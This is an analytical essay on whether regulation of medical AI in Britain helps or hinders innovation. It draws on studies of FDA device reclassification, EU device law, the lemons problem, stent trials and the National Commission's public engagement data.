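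In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman made the classic attempt to measure how much regulation reduces innovation. After the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, the US Congress passed the 1962 drug amendments, which required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Peltzman used the pattern before 1962 to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without the law. The actual number was less than half his prediction. He also found little sign that the law had reduced the share of ineffective drugs, and concluded that it had left patients worse off on balance.

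His critics replied that the 1962 law was not the only thing that had changed. New drugs became rarer in other countries too, and some of the decline may have come from companies using up the easier discoveries. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas tried to separate the effect of the law from that of scientific depletion by comparing the United States with Britain. Research became less productive in both countries, but the fall was steeper in the United States, so the law plausibly explains some but not all of the American decline. Another weakness of counting drugs is that a breakthrough and a near-copy of an existing pill each count as one.

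### What happened when the FDA relaxed its rules

Rogers, an economist at Indiana University, made a better comparison, between what happened to established types of device that the FDA moved to a lower class and what happened to similar types that it did not move. Companies find the timing of these moves hard to predict. Twelve types, including soft contact lenses, moved from Class III to Class II on the FDA's own initiative. A larger number of lower-risk products, such as ventilator tubing, moved from Class II to Class I.

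| What Rogers measured | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents filed | Up by at least 140% | Up 62%, but not statistically significant in the preferred comparison |
| Companies new to the device type | Up 600% (from FDA applications) | Up 72% (from patents) |
| Price of procedures using the device | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Serious harm to patients | No consistent change; a possible rise in hospital admissions | Hospital admissions down 61–71% |

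The largest percentages start from very small numbers. Before a move to Class II, a typical device type had about eight patents and one application a year, and a company new to the FDA applied about once in ten years. But the increase in patents appeared against all three comparison groups, and other inventors cited the later patents two to three times as often, so companies were not just filing more minor patents. Companies with the least experience of the FDA increased their applications by about 850 per cent and the most experienced by about 50 per cent, as one would expect if approval costs deter newcomers most.

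Applications to enter the market jumped as soon as the new rules took effect, while patents rose gradually over the following years. Rogers suggests that companies had finished products waiting, some already on sale in Europe, and only later began inventing more.

This is good evidence that approval rules hold back invention and market entry, and it counts against the view that regulation and innovation always go together. How far the evidence applies to medical AI depends on why safety did not suffer, and Rogers gives two reasons.

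The first is the courts, where in the 1990s a company whose Class II device had FDA clearance could often use the clearance as a defence when an injured patient sued. Class I devices had no such protection, so moving a device to Class I made injuries more expensive for its manufacturer. Safety improved more at large companies, which had assets to lose, than at small ones, which could go bankrupt rather than pay. When the FDA deregulated another group of devices in 2015, after the defence had gone, safety did not change.

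In the American cases, one institution stepped back and another put more pressure on manufacturers. Britain may not have a second institution that could do this as well for AI. In the MHRA's call for evidence for the Commission, between 77 and 88 per cent of each main group of respondents said the law on liability for healthcare AI was insufficient or had gaps.

Rogers's other reason is that most of these products were old by the time the FDA relaxed their rules, and doctors and engineers had known for years how they could fail. Rogers estimates that moving a device type from Class III to Class II stops making harm more serious once the type has been around for about 30 years. For a move from Class II to Class I, the estimate is about 63 years. These figures come from fitting a straight line through a modest number of device types, so the exact ages deserve little weight. But it makes sense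 that relaxing the rules is less risky for older device types, and almost no AI product is anywhere near 30 years old. Rogers warns that relaxing the rules while people are still discovering how a product fails can encourage innovation and raise risk at the same time.

In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, Matthew Fiedler, a health economist at the Brookings Institution, raised further doubts about an earlier draft. The most serious was about the injury data. The FDA's database began including reports from hospitals in 1991, from distributors and volunteers in 1993 and from manufacturers in 1996, which makes it hard to compare injuries before and after a change in class. Rogers's 2025 version includes a check that counts injuries per procedure, but it could match procedures to only 15 of the device types moved to Class I. Fiedler also doubted that the results for Class III would apply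 to other high-risk devices, because the FDA had picked out the ones least like the rest.

The financial estimates are even less certain. Rogers now puts the benefit at roughly $53 million a year for each device type that moves. In a 2023 brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Rogers suggested that the United States might be forgoing as much as $55 billion a year by keeping about 2,500 types in Class II. Both figures rest largely on the value of patents, and neither measures improvements in care. Fiedler asked whether the estimate properly accounted for the cost of the research behind the patents.

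### Europe's stricter law

In 2017 the European Union adopted the Medical Device Regulation, which requires more evidence than the older directives did. This affects British patients because Great Britain still accepts the European CE mark.

In *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a review of 93 documents, Azamatov, Sadenova and Boldyryev (2026) put the median time from application to certificate at 19 to 22 months. In surveys, manufacturers have reported moving their first approvals and launches out of the EU. Azamatov and colleagues conclude that the evidence requirements do less to slow growth in general than to determine which firms can take part in the most regulated parts of the market.

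They also cite an economic model of what would happen if the EU compensated companies for delay with three more years of patent-like protection for Class III devices. With the American market included in the model, companies would put 5.6 per cent more effort into developing devices for Europe, a noticeable but not enormous increase.

Some companies have withdrawn products from the European market, and shortages and withdrawals helped to push the EU towards revising the law. The scale is hard to judge, because trade associations collect much of the evidence by asking their members what they plan to do. A manufacturer may drop a device because a new certificate costs too much, but also because the device is old, sells badly or has little evidence behind it. The percentage of products withdrawn does not separate harmful losses from those the law was meant to cause. Losing the only catheter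 small enough for a newborn baby is a serious loss, but the law may have had its intended effect if doctors lose the fifth version of a product whose maker could not show that it worked.

The European Commission's evaluation of the law found that the assessment process was overly complex and costly, and that countries applied the requirements inconsistently. It also acknowledged unintended harm to competitiveness and patient care. These criticisms carry more weight because the Commission proposed the law and has an interest in defending it. It is unclear how much patients have been harmed, and Azamatov and colleagues consider the evidence weakest on the law's effect on health services.

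People interviewed for *Stuck in translation*, a study of digital health, named both missing rules and complicated ones as major obstacles. A head of regulatory affairs at a drug company blamed a "high degree of partially relevant regulation" for delaying projects. Other participants said the lack of rules for digital health made large companies hesitate, because they were used to strict approval and put caution first.

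### Loosening the rules

The EU has started to change course, though only some of the changes are law:

- In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of its device rules, with less paperwork, statutory time limits and faster routes for breakthrough devices and those for rare conditions. Azamatov and colleagues, whose legal sources run to October 2026, still describe it as a proposal.
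- In May 2026 it published a separate regulation that sets a maximum time for each phase of an assessment. The organisations that assess devices will also have to publish how long they take and what they charge. This is law but does not apply until 25 February 2027.
- On 29 June 2026 EU governments gave final approval to the Digital Omnibus, which amends the EU's AI Act. Medical devices that use AI remain "high-risk" under the Act, but the obligations that go with that label will not apply to them until August 2028.

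The time limits fit Stern's results best, because they address uncertainty without changing the evidence required. The postponement of the AI Act instead gives companies one more year before they face an extra set of duties, whether or not those duties would have protected anybody. It is too early to see the effects of any of the three.

In the United States, the FDA revised two guidance documents in January 2026, one on software that supports clinical decisions and the other on low-risk wellness products, such as wearable devices that track health. Both revisions widened the range of products the agency does not intend to regulate actively. For example, the FDA relaxed its approach to software that gives a doctor a single recommendation where only one option is clinically appropriate. Because guidance describes how the agency intends to use its existing powers, a later FDA could tighten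 it without a new law.

Rogers's findings offer limited support for this second American change. The devices in that study were established and had spent years under closer supervision, whereas much of the software that benefits from the new guidance is recent and may never have had an FDA review. The better argument for the change is that many of the products carry little risk.

### What British companies and clinicians object to

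In the MHRA's call for evidence, 47 per cent of industry respondents called the current framework "somewhat restrictive" and another 18 per cent said it was "too restrictive" and stifled innovation. Among patients and the public, 77 per cent thought it somewhat or too loose. Among healthcare providers, 48 per cent found the rules restrictive and 38 per cent found them loose, while 52 per cent of clinicians and other health professionals found them loose and 37 per cent found them restrictive.

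One health professional wrote that the route into the NHS "creates unnecessary friction for safe, evidence-based innovation". The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare accepted in its report on research and engagement that over-regulation could slow access to useful technology and burden healthcare providers as well as developers.

The trade body techUK (2026) has given the most detailed list of complaints. It objects to "over-classification of AI as 'medical device'" and to a blurred line between medical products and general-purpose AI. It says that NHS organisations repeat checks others have already done, and it wants them to accept those assessments instead. It also says that unclear liability "fosters a pervasive fear environment". It proposes a fast track for low-risk products alongside a full route for riskier ones.

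Only some of this is a demand for less regulation. Taking more software out of device law would mean less regulation, and a fast track might too, depending on what it leaves out. But a company that wants one hospital to accept another's safety check is asking the NHS to organise its checks better, and a company that wants to know who pays when a patient is harmed needs more law on liability. Repeated checks also result partly from how the NHS buys technology, which the MHRA does not control.

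More surprisingly, although most companies called the framework restrictive, at least 57 per cent of industry respondents also disagreed that its requirements for clinical evidence were sufficient. Some may have meant that the requirements were unclear, since the question did not ask how they fell short. Companies with good evidence may also want their rivals to have to produce some. Either way, industry does not seem to want only deregulation.

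Radiologists, who have used AI longer than most doctors, blame gaps in regulation more than the burden of complying with it. Stephen Harden, the president of the Royal College of Radiologists, said in *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* that "gaps in the regulatory framework" had kept AI from fulfilling its potential. He expected better monitoring to give doctors the confidence to use it. Harden wants better care, while companies complain mostly about market entry, so the same reform might not satisfy both.

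### How much delay is worth accepting

A hypothetical example illustrates the disagreement. Suppose a company offers hospitals a new AI tool, and nobody can yet tell whether it is good or bad. A good tool would prevent 200 harms to patients a year. A bad one would cause 300 a year for three years before anyone noticed and withdrew it. The regulator has to decide whether to require a one-year review that always catches a bad tool.

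If the tool is good, the review costs 200 harms that the tool would have prevented during the year. If the tool is bad, the review avoids three years of damage, or 900 harms. Write *p* for the chance that the tool is bad. The review prevents more harm than it causes when

900 × *p* > 200 × (1 − *p*),

which is true when *p* is greater than 200/1,100, or about 18 per cent. If more than about one tool in five or six is bad, patients are better off waiting. If tools are usually better than that, the review does more harm than good, even though it never makes a mistake.

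If hospitals monitor the tool closely in use and withdraw a bad one after six months, a bad tool causes 150 harms instead of 900. The review is then worthwhile only if the chance that the tool is bad exceeds 200/350, or about 57 per cent.

| Time before anyone withdraws a bad tool | Harms it causes | Review pays if the chance of a bad tool exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | 900 | 18% |
| One year | 300 | 40% |
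| Six months | 150 | 57% |

The example leaves out good tools that are never made because the cost of review deters their developers. If a good tool would have been useful for five years, and one in ten developers of good tools gave up, the expected loss from reviewing a good tool would rise from 200 harms to 280. The thresholds would then rise to about 24 per cent with slow detection and 65 per cent with fast detection. A review that missed some bad tools would also be harder to justify. If the review took only six months and still caught every bad tool, the original thresholds would drop to 10 and 40 per cent.

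The arithmetic also gives equal weight to a harm that a bad tool causes and one that a good tool would have prevented. Many people disagree with that. The charity National Voices ran workshops for the Commission with 26 young people, unpaid carers and people with learning disabilities, who supported innovation but consistently put safety first. If a harm caused by a faulty tool counts double, the thresholds in the original example fall to 10 per cent with slow detection and 40 per cent with fast detection. A regulator who gives extra weight to harms caused by faulty tools will therefore ask for more testing than one who weighs all harms equally, even if both calculate correctly.

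In practice nobody knows *p*, and it will differ between a tool that sorts appointment letters and one that decides who gets a scan. That is a reason to vary the length of the review with the risk, as both techUK and the Commission want. The case for a lighter review also depends heavily on how quickly problems are detected. Cutting detection time from three years to six months more than triples the threshold, but this requires somebody to collect the results, recognise the pattern and have the power to stop the tool. A critic who wants to replace review before sale with monitoring afterwards is therefore relying on hospitals and regulators to monitor well.

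## How regulation can create a market for medical products

A hospital that cannot tell good software from bad has a reason not to buy any. The economist George Akerlof explained why in 1970, using second-hand cars as an example. The seller knows whether a car is sound or a "lemon", but the buyer does not, and so offers a price that reflects the average car. Owners of sound cars find the price too low and keep them. The average quality of the cars on sale then falls, buyers offer less, and more of the better cars leave the market. In the worst case nobody trades, even though many people would pay a fair price for a sound car if they could recognise one.

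A regulator that can reliably identify the good products may revive such a market. This is the best argument that regulation can enable innovation as well as slow it down.

### A worked example

Suppose half of the AI tools on offer are worth 100 to a hospital and the other half are worth nothing. A good tool costs its maker 60 to supply, and a bad one costs next to nothing. If hospitals could tell them apart, they would pay up to 100 for a good tool, and buyer and seller would have a gain of 40 to share. A hospital that cannot tell them apart will pay at most 50, the average value. Makers of good tools would lose at least 10 on every sale at that price, so they withdraw. Hospitals realise that only bad tools remain and stop buying.

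If a test always separates good tools from bad and costs the maker 15 per sale, a good tool costs 75 in total. It can sell for up to 100, so its maker returns to the market. The test reduces the gain from each sale from 40 to 25, but without it no good tools were sold. If the test costs more than 40, a good tool costs more than any hospital will pay, and the market disappears again.

| Situation | Most a hospital will pay | Full cost of a good tool | Result |
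|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 50 | 60 | Good tools withdraw |
| Reliable test costing 15 | 100 | 75 | Trade, with a gain of 25 per good tool |
| Reliable test costing 45 | 100 | 105 | Good tools withdraw |
| Test costing 15 that passes half of the bad tools | 67 | 75 | Good tools withdraw |
| No test, but 70 per cent of tools are good | 70 | 60 | Trade, with a gain of 40 per good tool |

An unreliable test can be as useless as no test. At a cost of 15, makers of good tools stay only if at least three-quarters of the tools that pass are good, so the test must stop at least two-thirds of the bad ones. This is a problem for Class I software whose makers declare its compliance themselves. Their mark stops a bad tool only if its maker is unwilling to make a careless or false declaration. The law gives makers some reason to be honest, but a hospital learns much less from a self-declared mark than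 from an outside reviewer's certificate.

If most tools are good, hospitals will buy without a test, and a compulsory test only reduces the gain from 40 to 25. The case for testing is much stronger if bad tools do harm. If a bad tool did the hospital 50 worth of harm instead of just being useless, the average value in the last row of the table would fall from 70 to 55, and sellers would withdraw the good tools.

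The number of customers matters too, because most of the cost of a test is fixed. A test that costs 1,500 adds 15 to the cost of each sale if 100 hospitals buy the tool, but 50 if only 30 do. So the same rule could create a market for software that reads chest X-rays and destroy one for software that detects a rare disease.

### Can the market solve the problem itself?

In *Pharmaceutical Lemons* (2007), Ariel Katz, a law professor at the University of Toronto, applied Akerlof's reasoning to drugs and challenged the idea that drug regulation and innovation are necessarily at odds. Nineteen years later, ai@cam made a similar argument about AI. Katz describes approval as a service to the industry as well as a burden, because it certifies quality, which companies would struggle to do themselves.

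The medicine trade before approval laws shows what can happen without regulation. In 1891 a London company promised £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its "carbolic smoke ball" as directed. A Mrs Carlill used one, caught influenza and won her £100 in court. The manufacturer responded by doubling the reward and adding eighteen ailments to the list of those the ball supposedly prevented. In the United States at that time, buyers had little chance of telling the few medicines that helped from the many that did not.

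Drugs are harder to judge than cars, because a patient who recovers may never know whether the drug was responsible. Economists call such products credence goods, because buyers have to take their quality on trust even after using them. Much medical AI is similar. A hospital that buys software to warn when patients are about to deteriorate can count the alarms and the deaths, but not how many patients would have died without the software.

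Katz considers several ways a market might cope without a state regulator. Companies can offer warranties or build up a brand, and one that sells many products has more to lose from a scandal. Competitors can expose each other's failures, although they often lack the data, and a warning about one drug may make patients suspicious of every drug in its group. Doctors can advise their patients, but no single doctor treats enough people to tell whether a new drug works. Without credible evidence, Katz argues, doctors average out the companies' claims just as patients do.

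Private certifiers can test products, but somebody has to pay them. The American Medical Association twice set up schemes to keep useless medicines out of the advertising in its journal, but abandoned both. It dropped the second in the 1950s mainly because it needed the advertising income, according to a history that Katz cites.

None of this proves that only a government can create such a market. Katz's stated aim was only to draw attention to a benefit that cost-benefit studies had left out. He also accepts that without compulsory approval, drug companies would still have to run long and expensive trials to persuade cautious doctors. The same could happen with AI if enough hospitals refused to buy untested tools. A few large teaching hospitals might insist on evidence, and smaller ones could copy their choices, but each hospital would be tempted to let another pay for the testing.

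### What a regulator's veto adds

Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009), in *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*, worked out mathematically how approval could increase the use of a product. Their model, later published in a journal as *Approval regulation and endogenous consumer confidence* (2010), begins with a company and a regulator who are both unsure how good a new product is, though the company knows more. The company can pay to run experiments, and both sides see the results. It then decides whether to apply for approval or give up.

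The regulator has a higher standard than the company and can keep the product off the market. To win approval, the company runs more experiments than it otherwise would. The results reduce doctors' and patients' uncertainty about the products on offer, which makes them more willing to try one and quicker to switch to a better one. In the model, this happens even if users do not mind risk and even if approval does little to improve the quality of the products that reach the market.

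Carpenter and colleagues cite real-world evidence from the economist Marc Law, who found that Americans ate more of the foods that their states regulated. This is consistent with the idea that rules create confidence, but it is a correlation from a different industry in an earlier century.

The model leaves out some of the costs of approval, so it cannot show that approval is worthwhile overall. It also assumes that users learn the results of the experiments without effort. Carpenter and colleagues add that the effect on confidence disappears if people think the company has deceived the regulator or is colluding with it. The model's result also depends on the regulator's power to veto a product. The MHRA does not review an ordinary Class I app before sale, so its maker has no regulatory reason to run the extra experiment.

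### How much testing is best?

Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, estimated how much testing before sale justifies the delay and expense. They studied coronary stents between 2004 and 2013. Both the United States and the European Union checked that stents were safe, but the FDA also required proof of effectiveness, usually from large randomised trials. Their data covered monthly prices and use at 372 American hospitals and 416 in five European countries, including the UK.

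| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Products with a published trial before sale | 86% | 20% |
| Median number of patients in those trials | 1,313 | 280 |
| Median time in trials | 28 months | 19 months |
| Average number of stents on the market | 11 | 39 |

European doctors had more stents to choose from and could use those sold in both places ten months earlier on average, but American doctors knew more about the stents they had.

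Grennan and Town tested whether the extra knowledge was valuable by comparing two groups of stents already on sale in Europe, those that were also going through American trials and those that were not. Doctors seemed about equally unsure of both groups when they first went on sale. As the American trials went on, European doctors' use of the stents in those trials increased and became steadier. Their use of the other stents showed neither change. Doctors seem to have learned from the trials and valued what they learned.

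Grennan and Town then built a model of the market to estimate what would have happened under other rules. With European levels of testing, about 24 per cent of patients examined for a possible stent would receive one. Without testing, the figure would be 12.5 per cent, because doctors would choose other treatments over a device they were unsure about. With an extra year of American-style trials, it would be 28 per cent.

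The best policy in the model was to require trials 16 or 17 months longer than Europe's. This would have raised the combined benefit to patients and companies, after costs, by 4 to 6 per cent. American policy was close to that optimum. Peltzman, by contrast, had concluded that the 1962 drug law left American patients worse off, though the two studies cover different products and periods.

These results support the benefit claim well. They also give some support to the precondition claim, since losing half of a market would count as losing "much of" it. But that estimate is the least certain part of the study, because every stent in the data had passed at least the European checks, so nobody could observe how doctors would respond to an untested one. Grennan and Town treat the figure as an illustration.

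The study also confirms that extra testing is worthwhile only up to a certain cost. Grennan and Town assumed that each extra month of trials cost a company $1.6 million. In the version of the model where high costs keep some companies out, doubling this cost reduced the best extra trial time from 16 months to seven. At five times the original cost, no extra testing was worthwhile. The same was true if stents varied only half as much in quality, because there was less to discover. The size of the benefit depends heavily on such assumptions. An earlier draft of *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* put Europe's potential gain at 20 per cent.

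European doctors also got much of their information free from American trials. Once Grennan and Town allowed for this, the gain from stricter European rules fell to between 1 and 3 per cent. A medium-sized country might therefore do well to let others pay for expensive trials, which is one argument for Britain's continued acceptance of the CE mark. The argument is weaker for AI than for stents, because Grennan and Town found that information about a stent was worth about the same in every hospital, whereas an AI tool that works in an American hospital may not work in a British one.

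The study should be applied to AI with caution for other reasons too. Grennan and Town measure the value of testing for effectiveness on top of basic safety checks, and they leave out any effect on earlier stages of invention. They also assume that manufacturers were as unsure about their new stents as the heart specialists who used them, so the study is not strictly about a market for lemons, in which sellers know more than buyers. The buyers of medical AI are often hospital managers who know far less than the seller, so independent testing could be worth more to them than it was to heart specialists.

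### Do British doctors wait for rules?

If uncertainty about quality holds back AI in the NHS, we would expect some doctors to ask for regulation, and some do. In the Royal College of Physicians' June 2025 survey, *Snapshot of UK physicians artificial intelligence in healthcare*, 36 per cent named lack of regulation as a main barrier to using clinical AI in the NHS, while 18 per cent named too much regulation.

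The college repeated the 36 per cent figure when it responded to the MHRA's consultation, calling lack of regulation "a key barrier to introducing AI safely". But four or five other barriers came higher in the survey:

- lack of clinical expertise in AI (74 per cent);
- difficulty connecting AI to other systems, such as patient records (70 per cent);
- poor compatibility between systems (65 per cent);
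- too few trained IT staff (55 per cent);
- incomplete data (51 per cent).

On this evidence, better rules would remove one obstacle but leave several bigger ones. However, the evidence is weak, because only 541 of the 18,808 doctors the college emailed (about 3 per cent) answered this question, and they may well have been unusually interested in AI or unusually worried about it.

Doctors' behaviour fits the theory less well than their stated views do. Of the 305 who answered a question about the AI tools they used, 69 per cent said they used personal access to ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot for clinical questions. Healthcare Management's *Over quarter of GPs use AI* reports a similar pattern in a survey of more than 2,100 general practitioners (GPs) by the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, and the Royal College of General Practitioners. In that survey, 28 per cent used AI in their work,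 and over half of those had obtained at least some of their tools themselves. The researchers described a "wild west" in which GPs had little consistent guidance on which tools to choose.

Many doctors, then, are not waiting for rules. But a doctor who looks something up on a chatbot risks only a few minutes and can ignore the answer. The lemons argument is about larger decisions, such as buying a diagnostic system, to which a hospital commits money, staff time and its reputation. Doctors can therefore use AI freely on their own phones while their hospitals hesitate to buy it. A survey of opinions cannot show that regulation would end this hesitation. That would require comparing what hospitals bought before and after a change in the rules.

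### The precedent of embryo research

Britain's licensing of research on human embryos is a well-known case of regulation that allowed a controversial science to continue. After the first birth from in vitro fertilisation (IVF) in 1978, the government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider what the law should permit. Its 1984 report recommended letting scientists study embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation, with a licence from a new statutory body.

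Many members of Parliament wanted to ban research on human embryos. A bill to do so won a large majority in an early House of Commons vote in 1985, but ran out of time. That year the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing scheme, which let scientists show that they could work within limits. Parliament made licensing a legal requirement in 1990, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority has run it since 1991. British scientists have since been able to do research that German law forbids.

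Regulation probably was close to a precondition here, because the likely alternative was a ban. But the mechanism differed from the one in the lemons argument. Licensing reassured politicians and the public that the research was morally acceptable, whereas product approval is meant to reassure buyers that a product works. Parliament is not close to banning AI from the NHS, so medical AI does not need regulation to avoid a ban.

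Embryo research was also easier to regulate than diagnostic tools are. The 14-day limit is a clear line that an inspector can check, and the authority licenses a modest number of clinics and laboratories. No comparable line separates safe diagnostic tools from unsafe ones, and the same tool may be safe in one hospital and unsafe in another.

Parts of the field developed without licensing. Scientists developed IVF before any licensing body existed. In 1998 researchers in Wisconsin became the first to isolate human embryonic stem cells, using private money because the US government would not fund the work. The British case is best read as evidence that regulation can protect a science from a political backlash. It would become more relevant to AI if a serious failure turned patients and politicians against the technology.

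### Note-taking tools

AI note-takers have spread through the NHS even though medical device law does not cover the simpler ones. They seem to be a counterexample to the claim that useful AI cannot spread without trustworthy institutions.

In October 2025, NHS England also invited suppliers to join a national registry of these tools, according to the NHS's *Latest news* page on digital regulation. Suppliers needed Class I device status and a current assessment against the NHS's standard criteria for digital technology. They certified their own compliance, so the registry was not a strict control, but it gave hospitals a list to start from.

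In July 2026 the MHRA confirmed that the simpler tools are not devices. On the same day, in NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), the two bodies said that hospitals remained responsible for using the tools safely. They said boards should make sure that staff are trained, clinicians review what the software writes, and contracts let the hospital audit the supplier and deal with model updates. NHS England also promised national help with adoption and a centre to collect evidence about what works. Note-takers are therefore good evidence that AI can spread without full device regulation, but not that it can spread without institutions.

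AI scribes are also easier to judge than most medical AI, because the doctor was in the room and can compare the note with what she remembers. The lemons argument therefore implies that regulation would matter less for such a product. But a doctor cannot check everything. The Royal College of Physicians argues in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* that these tools are "inference machines" because they decide which parts of a conversation matter. A tired doctor may spot a wrong dose but overlook the absence of a symptom that the patient mentioned once. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that doctors and patient advocates also object that the guidance relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess.

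Whether a product counts as a medical device depends on what its maker claims, so the MHRA's guidance also affects what hospitals can learn from those claims. In one of the guidance's examples, an ordinary note-taking tool counts as a device only because its maker says it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes".

Tying device law to a company's claims has one clear advantage, since it makes it risky to promise whatever will sell, as the smoke-ball manufacturer did. But it also discourages well-supported claims. In an uncertain market, the maker of a better product normally wants to say so and prove it. Here, a company with real evidence that its note-taker improves care has a reason to keep quiet, because making the claim would bring the product under device law. A hospital then cannot tell whether a company that makes no claim has a good product.

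techUK's statement *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026) welcomes the clarity of the guidance, but the physicians' college thinks the guidance may backfire. Anne Kinderlerer, who leads the college's work on digital health, warned that under-regulation now "risks a much larger correction further down the line", because patient harm could destroy confidence and lead to tighter rules. No failure on the scale she fears has yet occurred. If one did, good note-taking tools would suffer along with bad ones, since doctors would have no easy way to tell them apart.

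### Chatbots

Consumer chatbots are a harder case for ai@cam's argument. Nearly one person in ten now uses them for health advice, according to figures from the Commission's call for evidence, reported in the UK Human Rights Blog's *National Commission calls for evidence on the regulation of AI in healthcare* (2026). A general chatbot is a medical device only if its maker offers it for a medical purpose. No hospital selects it or supervises its use, and people using it at home often cannot tell a good answer from a bad one.

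The lemons argument can explain why people use chatbots anyway. Chatbots cost little or nothing, so someone who expects an average answer to be of some use will use them. In the worked example, a hospital that would pay no more than 50 for an unknown tool would take one for free. The companies that make the leading chatbots also have large businesses to protect, which is one of the private safeguards Katz describes.

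But an unregulated health product can sell well and still do more harm than good. Katz quotes the journalist Samuel Hopkins Adams, who estimated in 1905 that Americans would spend about $75 million that year on patent medicines. Much of what they bought was alcohol, opiates or fraud.

Chatbots would count as innovation of the kind "we hope for" if they helped people get the right treatment sooner or avoid pointless appointments, and if these gains outweighed the harm from wrong answers. Usage figures don't show whether this is happening. If good studies did find a lasting net benefit, chatbots would be a counterexample to the precondition claim, because they have spread with so little involvement from health regulators, independent evaluators and hospitals. ai@cam could still say that "much of" the innovation in health care needs institutions, but it would have to explain why diagnosis in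 a hospital depends on them when advice at home does not.

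## Public trust and what makes a regulator trustworthy

People can trust an institution that does not deserve it, and distrust one that does. The philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguished trust from trustworthiness in her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, *A Question of Trust*, and has developed the distinction since. Trust is an attitude people take towards a person or body, while trustworthiness is a quality of that person or body, which for O'Neill means being competent, honest and reliable at a particular task. She thinks it is a mistake to want more trust in general. In her view, people should trust those who deserve it and refuse those who do not, which requires evidence they can judge.

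The Cambridge argument depends on both trust and trustworthiness. The argument is that innovation depends on trustworthy institutions, but patients respond to the institutions they trust, which may not be the same ones. A regulator could do excellent work without affecting public confidence because patients had never heard of it. Patients could also trust an untested tool because it carried the NHS logo.

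ai@cam writes that public confidence "will not come from PR campaigns". Such campaigns can persuade some people, but a company could run the same campaign for a dangerous tool as for a safe one, so it gives a sceptical patient no reason to change her mind. If the tool then fails, the earlier reassurance damages confidence further.

In May 1990, people in Britain were worried that bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, might spread to humans. The agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. In 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably infected people. Lord Phillips, who led the official inquiry, concluded in 2000 that ministers had not lied, because they believed the risk was remote. But he judged their campaign of reassurance a mistake and found that the public felt betrayed.

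ai@cam instead recommends measures such as demonstrable safety and clear routes to redress, which are harder to fake. O'Neill makes a similar point with the example of a shop that lets her return socks without asking questions. The shop has made itself vulnerable to her, which it could not afford to do if its socks were bad. A company that has to compensate patients for its tool's mistakes is vulnerable in the same way.

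### Whom the Commission heard from

The Commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people. In *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, the MHRA called this the largest engagement of its kind on healthcare technology in the UK. The main exercises differed a great deal in size and method:

| Exercise | Who took part | Main strength or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Health Foundation survey, July to October 2025 | 8,000 members of the public and 2,027 NHS staff | Large, but drawn from an online panel |
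| Ipsos poll, December 2025 | 2,214 adults | Random sampling of addresses, so the best guide to how common a view is |
| Call for evidence, December 2025 to February 2026 | 761 individuals and organisations | Anyone could reply, so those with strong views probably did |
| Discussions with professional bodies, February and March 2026 | 117 people from 31 organisations | Detailed knowledge of practice, but professional interests too |
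| National Voices workshops, March 2026 | 26 young people, unpaid carers and people with learning disabilities | Reached people whom surveys often miss, in very small numbers |
| Health Foundation workshops, March and April 2026 | 78 members of the public | Time to learn and discuss, but too few people to measure opinion |
| Open online meeting, May 2026 | 363 people who joined live | Showed what an interested audience wanted to ask |

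The Health Foundation survey and the Ipsos poll had 12,241 respondents in total, and all the other exercises in the table had fewer than 1,400 participants combined. So almost all of the 12,000 seem to have filled in a questionnaire. Most of those answered a survey that the Health Foundation has run every year since 2023 and had started that July, before ministers announced the Commission. This doesn't make the surveys any worse, but "engagement" suggests more contact than most of these people had.

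The most quoted figure, the 73 per cent who thought the present framework insufficient for safety and performance, comes from the call for evidence and is one of the weakest, because respondents were self-selected and may not have known what the framework required. The government, the MHRA and the commissioners all promoted the call, and 511 of the responses came from individuals and 238 from organisations. Some health professionals who replied did not know that the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme covers devices.

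Differences between groups are more informative, because every group answered the same question. In the MHRA's (2026) results, 81 per cent of patients and the public thought the framework insufficient for safety and performance, including 46 per cent who felt this strongly. Only 5 per cent of industry respondents felt it strongly. On transparency, 83 per cent of patients and the public thought the framework insufficient, compared with 54 per cent of industry respondents. The gap was widest on data governance and privacy, where 82 per cent of patients and the public thought the rules insufficient. Among industry respondents, 37 per cent thought them insufficient and 48 per cent thought them sufficient.

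The Ipsos poll is a much better guide to national opinion. Support was highest for administrative uses of AI and lowest for triage and prioritisation, where AI helps decide who gets care first. People found every use less acceptable without human oversight, with the largest drop for high-risk clinical uses. Many thought AI should be at least as safe as the best health professionals, and a minority thought it could never be safe enough. On regulation, people prioritised patient safety, accountability and explainability over innovation, speed and economic benefit.

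But over a quarter of these people could not say where the NHS uses AI. The Health Foundation's larger survey also found low awareness, particularly among older people and those on lower incomes. Support for AI has grown a little since 2024, though mainly among people with higher incomes and for administrative tasks. Women, people aged 16 to 24 and those with low or insecure incomes tended to be more worried.

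To address participants' lack of knowledge, the Health Foundation ran its workshops over three sessions, with expert advice and real examples of AI in use. It drew five principles from the discussions, including that accuracy is the public's top priority, that human oversight is a critical condition for using AI, that regulation should be in proportion to risk, and that no group should get worse care because of AI. Participants also wanted someone to keep monitoring tools after approval.

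A weakness of the method is that the organisers choose the experts, the examples and the questions. Representatives of the Commission helped to design the research and could sit in on the discussions. Jennifer Dixon, who runs the Health Foundation, was a commissioner. None of this means that anyone steered the participants, but people invited to discuss what good regulation looks like are unlikely to conclude that regulation hardly matters.

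National Voices asked its three groups similar questions and got more concrete answers. People wanted plain-language information, the chance to speak to a person and, where needed, a way to opt out. They cared more about who would answer for any harm than about a technical explanation of the AI. Participants with learning disabilities set "red lines" around high-stakes decisions and warned that one serious mistake could easily destroy their trust.

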